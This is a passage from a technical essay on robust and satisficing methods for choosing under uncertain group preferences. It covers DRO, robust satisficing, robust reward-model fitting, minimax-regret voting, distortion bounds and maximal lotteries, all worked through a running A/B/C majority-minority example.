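| Radius ρ | Worst average for A | Worst average for B | Worst average for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | A |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | A or B |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 | B |

DRO picks A below a radius of 0.1 and B above it. It never picks C, because C beats B only at radii below 0.05, where A scores well above both. With KL divergence, the switch from A to B happens at a radius of 0.028, which is the distance to the same group, p = 0.7, on a different scale.

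Suppose the radius represents sampling error, and the chooser sets it to the 95% margin of error for a survey of N people, about 0.78/√N. DRO then picks B with up to 61 respondents and A with 62 or more. Like the Bayesian correction earlier, this caution disappears as data accumulate. If the radius instead represents change in the group, say because 15% of residents may move away before the policy takes effect, a bigger survey doesn't shrink it and the choice remains B.

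The chooser can also put the ambiguity set around its own probabilities for p, which were 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The choice then switches from A to B at a total variation radius of 0.25, where the worst case moves all the probability from p = 0.9 to p = 0.6 and lowers the mean to 0.7. A radius of 0.2 therefore leads to B when it applies to the people in the group and to A when it applies to the chooser's beliefs.

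Radii are harder to set when people differ in many ways. Li and colleagues' guarantees use the Wasserstein distance between the sample distribution and the true one, which shrinks roughly as N^(−1/m) for N samples of m-dimensional data when m is above 2. With ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as much data.

### Fixing a target instead

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from a target, meaning a threshold for average performance, and leave the radius open. Their chooser accepts that the target may be missed if the estimate is wrong, but wants the shortfall to grow as slowly as possible with the size of the error. For a target t on average welfare, the chooser minimizes k subject to

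t − E_P[u(x)] ≤ k · d(P, P̂) for every possible distribution P.

The smallest k that works for an option is its fragility. An option that misses the target even when the estimate is exactly right has no finite k, so it is excluded.

Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the target is 7.1. B always gives 7, so it misses the target at p = 0.8, where the permitted shortfall is zero. For A and C, the shortfall per unit of error is

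A: (7.1 − 10p) / (0.8 − p), and C: (7.1 − 4 − 4p) / (0.8 − p).

Both ratios are largest at p = 0, where they are 7.1/0.8 = 8.875 for A and 3.1/0.8 = 3.875 for C, so the chooser takes C.

| Target | Fragility of A | Fragility of B | Fragility of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 8.125 | 0 | 3.125 | B |
| 7.1 | 8.875 | Misses the target | 3.875 | C |
| 7.5 | 9.375 | Misses the target | Misses the target | A |

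B is chosen for targets up to 7, although C ties with it for targets up to 4. C is chosen for targets above 7 and up to 7.2, and A for targets above 7.2 and up to 8.

Info-gap theory leads to a different choice when the target is 7.1. It favors A because the estimate of p can be off by 0.09 before A misses the target, compared with 0.025 for C. The fragility model also accounts for how badly each option does when the error is larger. At p = 0.5, for example, A averages 5 and C averages 6.

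The preference for C depends on remote possibilities, since the fragilities above come from a group with no majority members. If the chooser could rule out any p below 0.7, A would be the less fragile option at 7.1, with a fragility of 1 against 3 for C. Leaving the range open means the chooser doesn't have to set a radius, but the most extreme cases then strongly affect the result.

If the true distribution is within r of the estimate, average welfare is at least t − kr, so lower fragility k gives a stronger guarantee. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2022) combines this with a known bound on how far a sample is likely to be from the truth, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability when the data are light-tailed. For C and a target of 7.1, average welfare is at least 6.71 if the error in p is at most 0.1. The true average at p = 0.7 is 6.8.

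Long and colleagues suggest setting the target a tolerated percentage below the best score under the estimate, which is 8 in the running example. A tolerance below 10% selects A, a tolerance of at least 10% but below 12.5% selects C, and a tolerance of 12.5% or more selects B.

A percentage tolerance only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. If we added 10 to every utility, a 10% tolerance would allow a loss of 1.8 points instead of 0.8, and the chooser would switch from C to B. DRO doesn't have this problem. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the worst case, so the ranking doesn't change (*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2019). Since Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, a satisficer who uses them should state the tolerated loss in points.

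### Why the two methods often agree

DRO and the fragility model look quite different, but Wang, Ran and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, show how closely they are related. Their proof uses a form of DRO in which the chooser picks an option, a target t and a fragility k together. Written for welfare, DRO maximizes

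t − ρk

under the same constraint as the fragility model. Robust satisficing fixes t and minimizes k. If DRO's solution has a certain target, a satisficer who adopts that target can therefore choose the same option.

The converse can fail, as C shows. If each option's target is its average at the point estimate, B has a target of 7 and a fragility of 0, C has 7.2 and 4, and A has 8 and 10. Their DRO scores are 7, 7.2 − 4ρ and 8 − 10ρ, the same worst-case averages as before. On a graph of target against fragility, the straight line from B to A passes through 7.4 at a fragility of 4, and C lies below it at 7.2. No value of ρ therefore makes C the best option under DRO, but a satisficer with a target of 7.1 chooses C.

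Kurtz and van Parys (2026) prove in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that such gaps disappear under convexity. Roughly, if the chooser can blend options smoothly and costs meet the convexity conditions, some satisficing solution is also a DRO solution for some radius. They conclude that satisficing is then robust optimization "in disguise".

Allowing lotteries over the three options makes the set of choices convex. A lottery that picks A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9 has an expected average of 7.1 at the point estimate and a fragility of 1, so it easily beats C. It is also one of the lotteries that DRO rates best at ρ = 0.1, as the theorem predicts. But it leaves the minority with 0 one time in ten, whereas C guarantees them 4. If a group has to live with one outcome, C may well be preferable, and in that case the two methods really do differ.

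### When DRO is too cautious

DRO becomes overly cautious when the chooser has no good bound on the error. Kurtz and van Parys call predictions "wild" when they are usually accurate but have no useful guarantee, which they consider typical of modern machine learning. The ambiguity set must then include nearly every distribution. If p could take any value in the running example, DRO would choose an option that gives everyone 4.1 over A and C, whose worst cases are 0 and 4. At the point estimate, that choice gives up almost half of A's average.

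They propose a rule that doesn't require choosing a single radius. For every radius in a range, it measures how far an option's worst case falls short of the best worst case available at that radius, and it picks the option whose largest gap is smallest. Suppose the true radius lies between 0 and 0.2. A's largest gap is 1 point, at a radius of 0.2, and B's is also 1, at a radius of 0. C's is 0.8, so the rule picks C. If the range extends to 0.8, the largest gaps are 7 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so the rule picks B. The choice still depends on the range, but the rule also limits how much B gives up for its guarantee, to at most 1 point at any radius in the range.

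Li and colleagues compared DRO with robust satisficing on simulated regression problems. In one test, the coefficients were 2 and −1 in the training data and 1.8 and −0.9 in the test data. The two methods had similar errors at their best settings, but within 15% of those settings, DRO's mean squared error rose to as much as 0.30, while satisficing's stayed at 0.125 or below.

In this problem, every satisficing tolerance has a matching DRO radius that gives the same solution. The result is therefore about which parameter is easier to set and isn't evidence against DRO's solutions. The test also suited both methods, because they shrink coefficients toward zero and the simulated change did the same. Li and colleagues say they chose this kind of change deliberately. In other simulations, satisficing beat ordinary fitting when the sample was small or the change was large, but it was no better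 when the change was small.

Analysts usually choose either parameter by cross-validation. They fit the model with several settings on part of the data, test each on the rest, and keep the one that does best. *Tractable Robust Supervised Learning Models* finds that a target is easier to tune this way than a standard regularization penalty, and that good targets fall within a narrow range across popular datasets. Ramachandra and colleagues report that satisficing generally beat DRO in these studies when both parameters were set by cross-validation, and that Long and colleagues' numerical studies of portfolios and production planning also favored satisficing. This is decent evidence that satisficing is useful in practice, although Sim, one of its inventors, co-wrote several of these papers.

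Cross-validation can show how much protection the chooser needs against sampling error, but not how much is needed against a change in the group or against having missed some people in the sample. This is a serious limitation for collective preferences. The held-out people come from the same pool as the rest, so the radius that scores best is the one whose choice does best for that pool on average. With a large sample from the running example, 80% of the held-out people belong to the majority, and any radius below 0.1 looks best because it selects A.

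A satisficer isn't necessarily less cautious than a DRO chooser. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) studies a seller who doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay. Under both methods, the seller draws a price at random from the same family of distributions, and a formula pairs each DRO radius with a satisficing target that gives identical prices. In practice, though, a seller might use the revenue that DRO guarantees as the target.

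With that target, satisficing gives buyers with low valuations a better chance of buying than DRO does, and under a common condition on the estimated distribution, every buyer is at least as well off. This is because the satisficer guards against much larger errors in the estimate. For example, if valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a DRO seller with a radius of about 0.03 guarantees revenue of 0.2, but a satisficer with a target of 0.2 acts like a DRO seller with a radius of about 0.14. The benefit to low-valuation buyers is a by-product of protecting revenue. In simulations, satisficing earned more when true valuations were concentrated at the low end or when the estimate was already good, and DRO earned more in the other cases.

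### Calibrating against past errors

A chooser who has made similar estimates before can get the missing scale from the record of past errors. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which works with any forecasting model.

Suppose a planner estimated the majority's share in 19 earlier groups and later learned the true shares. The planner sorts the 19 errors from smallest to largest in size. For 90% coverage, the cutoff is the 18th error, since 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If a new group is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, its error is at most this cutoff with probability at least 90%.

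The planner can then use the cutoff as a DRO radius, choosing A if the cutoff is 0.08 and B if it is 0.12. The planner can instead set a target and minimize fragility, measured as the shortfall per unit of forecast error. Zhao and colleagues call this conformal robust satisficing. The error measure can treat overestimates and underestimates differently. That would be sensible here because only an overestimate of p makes A look too good.

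Under convexity and some further conditions, Zhao and colleagues show that the two versions produce the same set of decisions, so each coverage level has a matching target. Fragility then measures how much is lost by making the radius slightly larger. On a resource-allocation benchmark, their methods achieved 23% to 98% more than two robust methods that build their sets from similar past cases. Their methods also did about as well as trusting the forecast, while adding a guarantee.

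The 90% is an average over all groups, and Zhao and colleagues note that no method can guarantee it for each kind of group without further assumptions. If one group in ten is deeply divided, the set could miss the truth in every divided group and still reach 90% overall. The method also requires the chooser to learn the truth eventually. The chooser can learn a group's make-up from a census but has no comparable source for how strongly people felt about the options.

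### Robust preference learning without group labels

In RLHF, developers can add robustness when they fit the reward model or when they train the chatbot. During chatbot training, they might guard against a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts are general and 10% are medical. One chatbot scores 8 on general prompts and 3 on medical ones, for an average of 7.5, and another scores 7.4 and 7.2, for an average of 7.38. If the medical share could rise to 20%, the first chatbot's worst average is 7.0 and the second's is 7.36, so DRO selects the second. This case is fairly easy because developers can see the prompts.

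The comparisons themselves are harder. An ordinary reward model minimizes the average loss −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs in which someone chose y over z. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and fits the chatbot to the same comparisons, using

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / D(y) )

as the score, where π is the trained chatbot, D is the original one and β sets how closely π stays to D. Robust versions of both methods replace the average loss with its worst case over an ambiguity set. What they protect against depends on what the set permits to change.

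A Wasserstein ball can let the features of prompts and responses shift while each person's answer stays fixed. If the reward model is linear in the features and the features are unbounded, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus ρ times the size of the coefficients, so the algorithm is ordinary fitting with a penalty. Ramachandra and colleagues describe this link for classification in general, and fitting Bradley–Terry scores is a classification problem.

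**A changed population.** A KL ball keeps the recorded comparisons but changes how much each one counts. Its worst case is

min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ · log E[ exp(loss/λ) ] }.

In training, this means computing the loss on each comparison in a batch, weighting each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/λ), and updating the model on the weighted batch. The comparisons that the model predicts worst get the most weight. A smaller λ corresponds to a larger radius.

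In the choice between A and B, 80% of people choose A. Under the ordinary fit, the loss is 0.22 on each majority member's answer and 1.61 on each minority member's. With λ = 1, the minority's answers, which are a fifth of the total, at first carry half the weight. The model then adjusts, and its predicted share for A settles at 67%.

**Noisy labels.** If some answers are mistakes, giving more weight to badly predicted comparisons makes matters worse. One remedy reverses the sign and weights each comparison by exp(−loss/λ), so that surprising answers count less. Another assumes that a known fraction ε of the answers have flipped and uses the corrected loss

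[ (1 − ε) · loss(y over z) − ε · loss(z over y) ] / (1 − 2ε),

which equals the loss on the true answers on average. Both treat a rare answer as a probable error. With ε = 0.1, the estimated share for A rises from 80% to 87.5%. With ε = 0.2 it rises to 100%, and the minority has disappeared from the estimate.

| Method | What it guards against | Estimated share choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | Nothing | 80% |
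| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.1, one feature | Shifts in prompts and responses | 70% |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.1 | A change in how many people prefer A | 70% |
| KL weights, λ = 1 | A changed mix of the same comparisons | 67% |
| Reversed weights, λ = 2 | Noisy labels | 94% |
| Known flip rate, ε = 0.1 | Noisy labels | 87.5% |

(The Wasserstein row assumes that A and B differ by one unit on the feature.)

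To choose the right kind of robustness, developers therefore need to know whether an unusual answer is a mistake or a real preference. Saravanan and colleagues' analysis of repeated questions showed that developers cannot determine this from anonymous single answers.

If the population changes, a robust fit predicts choices better. When the share choosing A falls to 60%, the robust model, which predicts 70%, has an average loss of 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary model. If nothing changes, the robust model's loss is slightly higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.50 for the ordinary model. But both models rank A above B. Total variation produces a tie only at a radius of 0.3, and the KL weights never produce one, because they divide the score gap by 1 + 1/λ without changing its sign.

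DRO on average welfare switched to B at a radius just above 0.1 because average welfare reflects how much the minority loses under A. A robust reward model accounts only for uncertainty about how many people prefer A. It leaves out the size of the effects, which are a loss of 7 points for a minority member under A and a gain of only 3 for a majority member.

Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers use only the order of the scores, so they would behave as before in this example, but DPO also responds to the size of the gap between scores. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities for A and B, the chatbot picks A 80% of the time after ordinary training and 67% of the time with the KL weights. With β = 0.1, it picks A more than 99.8% of the time in both cases. Robust training can change rankings when many options share the same features, but the method doesn't ensure that the changes favor a minority.

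### Whether the ball reaches the minority

One objection is that an ambiguity set around pooled data may contain no distribution that represents a minority's preferences. This is usually correct if the distribution must consist of that minority alone. For a minority that makes up a share m of the data, such a distribution is at a total variation distance of 1 − m and a KL divergence of log(1/m) from the pooled data.

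| Minority's share of the data | Total variation radius needed | KL radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 |

A KL ball of radius 0.1 contains only subgroups that make up at least 90% of the data. A ball large enough to include a 20% minority also includes every other subset of that size, including the one with the most mistaken answers. Without group labels, the method can't distinguish that subset from the minority.

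The objection is weaker when the chooser knows everyone's utilities. DRO switched to B in the running example even though its ambiguity set contained no group with a minority much above 30%. The set only has to reach the point where the minority's losses outweigh the majority's gains, which with these utilities requires a radius of 0.3 − m. But smaller minorities require a larger radius, 0.1 for a 20% minority, 0.25 for a 5% minority and 0.29 for a 1% minority. A chooser who sets the radius from sampling error will almost never protect the smaller two, since any reasonable survey has a margin of error well below 0.25.

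The protection also assumes that the chooser knows what the missing people would want. If the sample contained no minority members, no KL ball would include them at any radius. A total variation ball could include unknown people, but it would have to allow for people who get 0 from any of the options, including B. The worst-case averages at p = 0.8 would then be 8 − 10ρ for A, 7 − 7ρ for B and 7.2 − 8ρ for C, and the chooser would switch to B at a radius of one-third instead of 0.1.

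The Pell Grant example is even harder because the company has only comparisons. Information about the grant loses four comparisons in five, and a total variation ball of radius 0.3 around that result is just large enough to produce a tie. That radius would also produce a tie on every question with a majority below 80%, and most of those questions have nothing to do with a vulnerable group. Training for the worst-off group avoids this loss of information but requires knowing who belongs to which group.

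## Choosing by vote when preferences are only partly known

Distributionally robust optimization worked well in the running example because the chooser knew everyone's utilities. Elections and surveys usually provide much less information. A ballot may list only a voter's top choice, and a survey may cover only a few pairs of options out of dozens. Voting theorists have several methods for choosing an option from such partial information. Most of these methods guard against a worst case, but their definitions of the worst case differ considerably.

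### Possible and necessary winners

Suppose every voter has a full ranking of the options, but the chooser has seen only parts of them. The chooser can fill in the missing parts in every possible way and apply the voting rule to each completion. Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, call an option a possible winner if it wins in at least one completion and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them.

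In the running example, the majority's share p is unknown and may be 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9. If the rule is to choose the option with the highest average welfare, B wins at 0.6 and A wins at 0.8 and 0.9. A and B are therefore possible winners, C is not, and there is no necessary winner.

If people always pick what is better for them, A is a necessary winner under Borda count, which means only that learning p would not change the result. But B is still better for the group if p is 0.6.

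Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, point out that these categories often fail to settle a choice. There is often no necessary winner, and identifying the possible winners only shortens the list. The chooser could put probabilities on the completions and pick the option most likely to win. In the running example, that is A, with probability 3/4. But this method counts only first places, so it has the vote-splitting problem that Mogensen and Thorstad found in plurality voting.

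### The minimax-regret winner

Lu and Boutilier propose choosing by regret, the gap to the best available option that Robust Decision Making also uses. Let s(a, v) be the score that a voting rule gives option a when the full preferences are v. Then

Regret(a, v) = max over b of s(b, v) − s(a, v).

The chooser finds each option's largest regret over all the preferences that fit the data, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Hyafil and Boutilier's *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* defines regret the same way for utilities that the chooser knows only roughly, and that version suits the running example.

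| Option | Regret if p = 0.6 | Regret if p = 0.8 | Regret if p = 0.9 | Largest regret | Lowest average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.4 |

Minimax regret and maximin are both presented as robust, and neither uses probabilities, but minimax regret gives A, while maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case, gives B.

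The main argument for minimax regret is that it gives the tightest guarantee of how close the choice is to the best one, as Lu and Boutilier (2020) emphasize in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*. A chooser who takes A can be sure that no other option would have been better by more than 1 point, while with B the gap could be 2 points.

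Regret also depends only on differences between options. Suppose every member of the majority is really 5 points worse off than the chooser thinks, whichever option the group takes. Preferences and regrets stay the same, but the lowest averages become 3 for A, 2.5 for B and 3.1 for C, so maximin switches from B to C. Comparisons can't reveal a shift like this, so maximin is a poor fit for scores based only on comparisons.

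Maximin guarantees a minimum level of welfare. B's average can't fall below 7, while A's could be as low as 6. Maximin also evaluates each option independently of the others, unlike minimax regret. Suppose a fourth option gives each majority member 6 and each minority member 10, so that it averages 7.6, 6.8 and 6.4 in the three cases. It raises A's largest regret to 1.6, so minimax regret now picks C, even though the fourth option's own largest regret, 2.6, is too high for it to be chosen.

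If an average of 6 would be a disaster for the group, B is the sensible choice. If 6 is tolerable, giving up as much as 2 points to avoid that average seems excessive. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on what counts as good enough, although neither rule has a threshold.

Minimax regret can also pick an option that is certain not to win. In an example adapted from Lu and Boutilier, 41 residents each approve two of five projects. Ten have approved the library and the pool, and another ten the pool and the park. The other 21 have yet to vote, but each will approve the library, the park or both, and none will approve the pool.

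The pool will finish with 20 approvals. It can't win, because either the library or the park will get at least 11 of the remaining votes and finish with at least 21. But choosing either one risks a regret of 21, since it could finish with only 10 while the other finishes with 31. The pool's regret is at most 11, so the pool is the minimax-regret choice. Lu and Boutilier don't see this as a defect, and they seem right, because the chooser knows that a better project exists but not which one.

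### Deciding what to ask

A chooser can also use regret to decide which questions to ask. In the running example, the useful question is whether p is above 0.7. A is best at both 0.8 and 0.9, so a survey that distinguishes between these values wouldn't change the choice.

Lu and Boutilier turn this idea into a procedure. At each step, the chooser finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, along with the rival responsible for that regret. The chooser then questions the voter whose answer could most narrow the gap between the two. The chooser can stop when the largest regret is small enough, which is a form of satisficing, or continue until it reaches zero, which means the option wins or ties however the missing preferences are filled in.

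They tested the procedure with Borda count on two sets of complete rankings, using the rankings to generate the voters' answers.

| Data | Comparisons per voter to prove the winner | With random questions | To learn every full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rankings of 10 kinds of sushi | 11.8 | 20.6 | 25 |
| 3,662 ballots ranking 12 candidates in Dublin North, 2002 | 18.6 | 31.2 | 33 |

In Dublin North, 5.8 comparisons per voter reduced the largest regret to 18% of its starting value. Accepting a candidate who is close to winning therefore saved more than two-thirds of the questions. In the tests, each voter's answers always matched a fixed ranking. Real respondents sometimes contradict themselves, so the savings would probably be smaller with them.

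Whoever chooses the questions can also influence the result. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2020) shows that minimax regret is open to this manipulation. For example, suppose six of ten voters rank three options in the order x, y, z, and four rank them y, z, x. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, y wins with 14 points, against 12 for x and 4 for z. An organizer who favors x asks the voters only whether they prefer x or y. Given their answers, the largest possible regret is 14 for x and 16 for both y and z, so x wins, even though every voter answered truthfully and the organizer applied the rule correctly. Fixing the questions in advance, or letting several parties choose them, would make such manipulation harder.

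### How much welfare a vote can lose

Even complete answers leave out how strongly people feel. Distortion measures how much this can reduce average welfare in the worst case. In the running example at p = 0.6, Borda count yields an average welfare of 6 when 7 was available, a ratio of 1.17, but other groups can lose far more.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* calculates it for groups in which each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and a shared comparison sharpness η. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

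(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The proof uses a group in which a small minority values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority gets nothing from the special option and a tiny benefit from each of the others. The size of the minority is set so that every pair of options splits the group 50/50.

With η = 10 and a majority benefit of 0.01, for instance, the minority makes up 4.8% of the group. The special option then has an average welfare of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other option. But the data look the same whichever option is special, so a voting rule can do no better than choose at random, and with many options it will nearly always choose wrong. As in the Pell Grant example, a few people need something badly and everyone else mildly prefers not to have it.

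Borda count does worse than this minimum. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the formula above, a bound that grows like η²/4.

| Sharpness η | How often people pick an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
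| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. When η is low, the chance of picking an option rises almost in proportion to the gap in utility, so strong preferences produce more lopsided results than weak ones. When η is very high, people pick the better option almost every time whether the gap is large or small, so the votes show only the order of their preferences. If people never make mistakes, the distortion of Borda count has no upper limit.

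Collecting more comparisons from each person could help, since a rule might find the special option from the pattern of one person's answers. But the lower limit still applies to any rule that rarely chooses an option that loses to every other option in a majority vote. Such rules include Borda count and most of the rules that voting theorists recommend.

### Maximal lotteries

One rule achieves the lowest possible distortion. Let M(x, y) = P(x over y) − P(y over x) be the margin by which the group prefers x to y. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution π over the options for which

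E[ M(x, y) ] ≥ 0 for every option y, when x is drawn from π.

On average, the lottery doesn't lose to any option, and at least one such lottery always exists. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery picks it with certainty. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several options.

The proof that this rule is optimal is short. Let W be average welfare. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the win rates satisfy

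P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ η · [ W(x)/4 − ℓ · W(y) ], where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the curve σ at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. If y is the option b with the highest average welfare, then averaging the inequality over the lottery makes the left side at least zero, because the lottery doesn't lose to b. Therefore W(b)/W(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which is equivalent to the lower limit above.

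A maximal lottery maximizes its worst-case margin against rival options. Any lottery has a margin of exactly zero against itself, so no lottery can guarantee more than zero, and one that reaches zero against every rival has the best possible worst case. Halpern and colleagues accordingly define a maximal lottery as a maximin strategy in a two-player game. The rule resembles satisficing because it only requires a margin of zero against each rival, but the chooser doesn't set that level. The worst case is the strongest rival option, and the rule takes the win rates as given.

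The running example illustrates this at p = 0.6, where B has the highest average welfare. The table uses utilities rescaled to between 0 and 1 and assumes that each option appears equally often in the comparisons.

| Sharpness η | A over B | B over C | C over A | Borda count picks | Maximal lottery picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | 51.5% | 51.0% | B | B |
| 5 | 50.2% | 55.4% | 51.4% | B | A 77%, B 20%, C 3% |
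| 10 | 57.2% | 54.2% | 46.4% | A | A |
| People never make mistakes | 60% | 40% | 40% | A | A |

At η = 1, the lottery and Borda count both find the best option, because the minority's strong dislike of A shows in the totals. At η = 10, both pick A, the worst option. At η = 5, the majorities form a three-way cycle, in which the lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by the widest margin, so A gets most of the probability. The lottery's average welfare is 6.2 on the original scale, compared with 7 for Borda count, which picks B.

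A maximal lottery has a better worst case than Borda count but can do worse for some groups. Someone who has a fair idea of what the group looks like may have little reason to choose a rule by its distortion.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to training chatbots. It uses no reward model and aims for a chatbot whose responses no rival chatbot would beat in more than half of comparisons. The rivals in training are usually versions of the chatbot itself. Halpern and colleagues note that the method has the same distortion guarantee when a KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to the original model, provided the chatbot is compared only with policies at least as close to that model.

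Under such a constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. *Distortion of AI Alignment* gives an example in which most people value response a at 1/η, b at 0 and c at 1, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the original chatbot almost never produces c, so training can only shift it between a and b. Both usually lose to c, but the minority gives b slightly more wins than a. The chatbot therefore learns to produce b, although a has far higher average welfare. The comparisons in this example come from a very different mix of responses than the chatbot produces. The paper leaves open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match.

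### Rules that do better than their opposites

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) sets a much lower standard than minimal distortion. They consider a group that has to adopt a voting rule for yes-or-no decisions before anyone knows what the proposals will be. A person's responsiveness is the probability that the outcome matches that person's preference. A rule's inverse always gives the opposite result, so someone with a responsiveness of 0.4 under the rule would have 0.6 under its inverse.

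If nobody's responsiveness is above one-half, everyone would do at least as well under the inverse rule, so the original would be hard to defend. Nakada and colleagues therefore call a rule robust over a set of probability distributions if at least one person's responsiveness exceeds one-half under every distribution in the set.

A rule provably passes exactly when the members can be given non-negative weights that make the weighted average of their responsiveness greater than one-half under every distribution in the set. If the set contains all distributions, only weighted majority rules that can't end in a tie pass.

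For a group with an odd number of members, simple majority is the only such rule that treats everyone alike. With an even number, ties are possible, so no rule that treats everyone alike meets the standard. The group can give someone a casting vote, as the US Senate does, or let the status quo win ties, as the British House of Commons does. The second option meets a weaker version of the standard, under which a responsiveness of exactly one-half is enough.

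Supermajority rules don't meet the standard when the set contains all distributions. Suppose nine people need six votes to approve a proposal. If exactly five vote yes, the proposal fails and only four people get what they want. If every vote went this way, with a random five in favor each time, everyone's responsiveness would be 4/9, compared with 5/9 under the inverse rule. But the two-thirds rule meets the standard if every distribution in the set gives exactly five yes votes a probability below one-half, so a group that expects few close votes can use it.

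The standard is very weak in another respect, because it requires only one person to do better than under the inverse rule. A dictatorship meets it, and so does simple majority in a group where the same 20% lose every vote. Responsiveness also counts every win equally, however much is at stake.

Weighting the votes can correct for this if the chooser knows the stakes. In a vote between A and B, a majority member gains 3 points if A wins and a minority member loses 7. If votes count in proportion to these stakes, A wins only if 3p > 7(1 − p), or p > 0.7. A also overtakes B in average welfare at p = 0.7, so a weighted vote on this pair always picks the better option.

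### When people disagree about the facts

Voters may also support the same rule for incompatible reasons. Nakada and colleagues imagine a group in which some members want to amend a constitution and others don't, and each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the votes. Everyone supports a two-thirds rule because they expect to win under it, but at most one side can be right. Theorists call this spurious unanimity. It is a problem for the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer one option to another if everybody does.

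In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) propose a more robust version of the principle. They take everyone's utilities as known and locate the uncertainty in people's beliefs about the world. Each person considers a range of probabilities plausible, and unambiguously prefers one policy to another if it has higher expected utility under every probability in that range. If everyone unambiguously prefers one policy to another, society must prefer it too.

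They prove that if people's tastes are diverse enough, a planner who follows this principle must maximize a weighted sum of utilities and use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. In their example, the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under some European climate policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The European Commission may then use only values between 40% and 50%.

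If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two governments' ranges would not overlap, and the Commission could follow the principle only by giving one government no weight. Danan and colleagues offer a weaker version, which applies only to policies whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way. It allows any average of values that at least one government finds plausible, so the Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%.

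A range of probabilities can leave several policies unranked, so the planner still needs a way to choose between them. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent method amounts to scoring each policy by

α · (lowest expected welfare) + (1 − α) · (highest expected welfare),

where α is the degree of caution and may differ between policies. We can apply this to the running example, with the three values of p as the range and the same α for every option. A scores 9 − 3α, B scores 7 and C scores 7.6 − 1.2α. The chooser takes A if α is below 2/3 and B if it is above. Maximin is the case α = 1.

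This formula helps a planner who is unsure what people want, but the robust Pareto principle doesn't. The principle determines whose forecasts the planner may use, and the uncertainty in the running example is about who is in the group.

### When preferences themselves have gaps

Some people can't rank every pair of options, and a planner may know a person's utilities only within limits. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, represents each person by a set of possible utility functions and asks how to combine these sets. He proves that no method can meet all of the following conditions:

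- It ranks every pair of options.
- It satisfies the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, so mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order.
- It is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, under all of their possible utilities.
- It ranks two options using only people's utilities for those two.
- It sometimes prefers one option to another.

A planner who gives up the first condition can prefer one option to another only when its weighted sum of utilities is at least as high under every possible set of utilities. This is coherent but often gives no answer. A planner who instead gives up independence can score each option by the lowest utilities that people might have for it, which always gives an answer. Danan also describes a two-stage process in which society uses the first method when it gives an answer and the second otherwise.

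Suppose p is known to be 0.6, but the minority's utility from A could be anything from 0 to 5. A's average is then between 6 and 8, so the first method can't rank it against B, which gives everyone 7. The second method uses A's lowest possible average, 6, and picks B. If p were 0.8, A's average would be between 8 and 9, and the first method would pick A.

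## Harm to minorities: whose threshold has to be met

Most of the rules so far compare options by average welfare or by votes, and an option can score well on either while a minority gets nothing. A chooser who worries about this can instead apply the threshold to each person and count how many people an option brings up to it.

Suppose a utility of 5 is good enough for a person in the running example. B brings everyone up to 5, while A and C bring only the majority up to it. B is therefore best whatever p is, and a survey to estimate p would waste money.

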